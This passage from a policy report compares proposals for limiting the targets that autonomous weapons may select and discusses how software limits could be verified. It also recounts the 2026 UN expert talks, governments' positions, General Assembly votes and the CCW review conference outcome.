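The ICRC puts less weight on approval of each strike. It would let some weapons select targets without it, but only objects that are military by nature, and only within its other limits. The two proposals therefore differ on particular weapons:

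| Weapon | Amoroso and Tamburrini | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| Munition that hunts radars in an empty desert | A person must approve each strike | Allowed with supervision and strict limits on area and time |
| Drone that finds soldiers and waits for approval | Allowed where no civilians are present | Outside its proposed rules, because a person decides |
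| Supervised gun that shoots intruders at a crewed base | Perhaps allowed as a defensive exception | Prohibited, because it targets people |

Amoroso and Tamburrini may not have meant to allow the gun in the last row, since their examples of defensive weapons all shoot at missiles, rockets or similar objects. But their wording does not exclude it.

Human approval of each strike helps most when a person can see something that the machine can't. An operator watching video may recognise an excavator that a classifier has labelled a tank, but gains little from looking at a radar's waveform, because the machine is better at comparing waveforms. Approval can also become a formality, as it reportedly did with Lavender. Amoroso and Tamburrini anticipate part of this problem, and want operators to be trained in the weapon's limits and weapons to be designed so that people can understand why they propose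 a target.

The ICRC's approach depends less on an operator's attention, so it is more convincing when the targets are radars or missiles. A learned classifier is more prone to error on land, so when the targets are tanks, requiring an operator's approval as well would be worth some loss of speed. But armies that face jamming would then lose much of the benefit of autonomy, and they are the most likely to object.

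### Who can check a limit written in software

If a drone's software confines it to ten square kilometres, its owner may be able to raise that limit to a hundred by changing one number. The same drone can operate at L3 one day and L5 the next, and an inspector looking at the airframe would see no difference.

Physical limits are easier to check than limits in software. A battery that lasts twenty minutes limits the search whatever the program does, and a munition whose only sensor is a radio receiver can't select people by their faces. Inspectors can verify both by taking the weapon apart. But hardware can enforce only crude limits, and software normally makes finer distinctions, such as between a launcher and a crane.

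Inspectors could compute a *hash* of that software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. This would show what was installed on the day of the inspection. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies store a record of what the operator saw and did in each engagement and deposit a hash of it. If someone later challenged a strike, the army could release the record, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered it since. The method can't show that the army made an honest record or that it recorded every strike.

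Governments are reluctant to go even that far. In September 2026 Turkey told the expert group that the group's report should not require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Without such access, a rival has little reason to believe that a software limit exists.

An army can much more easily check itself. It can have an office outside the unit that uses a weapon hold the digital keys that authorise changes to the weapon's library, classifier or minimum threshold. A commander who ran short of targets would then have to ask that office for a change, and the request would leave a record. This could have made it harder to lower Lavender's threshold on a day with few targets, if that happened as the officer described, but it wouldn't restrain a government that wanted the threshold lower.

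### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The treaty talks have moved away from specific limits on targets. Drafts by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) initially included several of the operational limits. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), limited the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

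The July 2026 draft no longer contained that restriction, and the ICRC objected to its removal in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC still supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, but proposed two additions. One would restore the restriction. The other would prohibit weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", and any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". This prohibition would limit what a target profile may contain, so it would apply however accurately the weapon recognised people.

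The group began its final session on 31 August and adopted its report by consensus early on 5 September. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

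Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the elements agreed at the talks define these weapons, affirm that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restrict systems that can't comply. But states including the United States and Russia insisted on changes, and the final text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

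These cuts matter for target criteria because designers write much of the profile during development, and a duty of reliability would have been a clear basis for demanding measured error rates. The remaining requirement, according to the chair's summary, is that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

The agreed elements do not seem to list permitted targets. They may keep a general instruction to limit types of targets, since the chair said part of the section on the human role essentially follows the 2023 report. If so, each government could still choose the types, and a government that regarded oil terminals as military objectives could include them.

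The definition is firmer because, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said the definition's exemption for attacks on a "specific group of targets" covers something like a particular enemy formation. If people choose only a category and the machine decides which members of it to attack, the weapon is still autonomous. An army therefore can't avoid the rules by calling "all tanks in this valley" a group. The American directive has a similar exception for "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so the chair's reading would be useful there too.

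Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep a provision that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. Some version of it seems to have survived, because Turkey stated for the record that the relevant paragraph allowed autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised. The provision would bar a weapon from adding cranes to its own target list, but it would not bar an officer from adding them.

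Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". The chair and Turkey used the phrase "control and human judgment" for the final version, which could let a government argue that some of the control may be automated. Greece said in another United Nations transcript that it preferred the earlier wording.

RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have banned all autonomous weapons, but the drafts clearly allowed some. The actual change may therefore have been narrower, perhaps an edit to the June draft's call for a human to assess legal obligations.

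### What governments want

The United States objects to human control as a legal standard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its argument that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is not a requirement of IHL but a new term that states interpret differently. The United States wanted the group to spell out existing IHL requirements and specific measures that help implement them. This argument has some merit, because an inspector can check a two-hour limit more easily than "control". But it would be more persuasive if the United States had not also helped remove reliability and traceability from the text.

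Russia sees no need for new prohibitions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that these weapons could reduce harm. He called human control important but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. Under that approach, a government could decide that writing the target profile is sufficient control.

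Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. It said another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing, and called for a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that, before the review conference, Austria joined Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument.

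The ICRC also wants binding rules because, in its view, states disagree about what limits existing international humanitarian law (IHL) imposes, and IHL doesn't answer every humanitarian and ethical question. The ICRC presents the new limits as additions to IHL, so a weapon that met them could still be unlawful in a particular attack.

RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists the American allies Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement to a treaty. China's position is less clear. RBC-Ukraine counts it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, but Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde as saying that China supports a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured".

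### The votes and the review conference

The UN General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but its votes show how isolated the opponents are. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), 152 countries supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 4 against and 11 abstaining. Another resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Neither resolution began treaty negotiations.

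On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers.

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any of its 128 parties can block a decision. When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which prevented states from adopting an agenda that day. In October, the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, as Excélsior reports, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year.

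The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Anews also reports that the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Around 100 countries had supported binding rules.

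The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said states still had to determine which weapons to ban and which to regulate. This reopens the question of target types, but under the same consensus rule. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) used a new dataset and text analysis to study the bargaining. It found that several great powers consistently opposed new rules while weaker states formed coalitions, and that this combination hindered the mutual concessions that consensus rules normally encourage.

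Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible forum. A treaty negotiated there could restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature and prohibit target profiles that represent people. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join, so at first the treaty would mostly bind states already willing to accept those limits.
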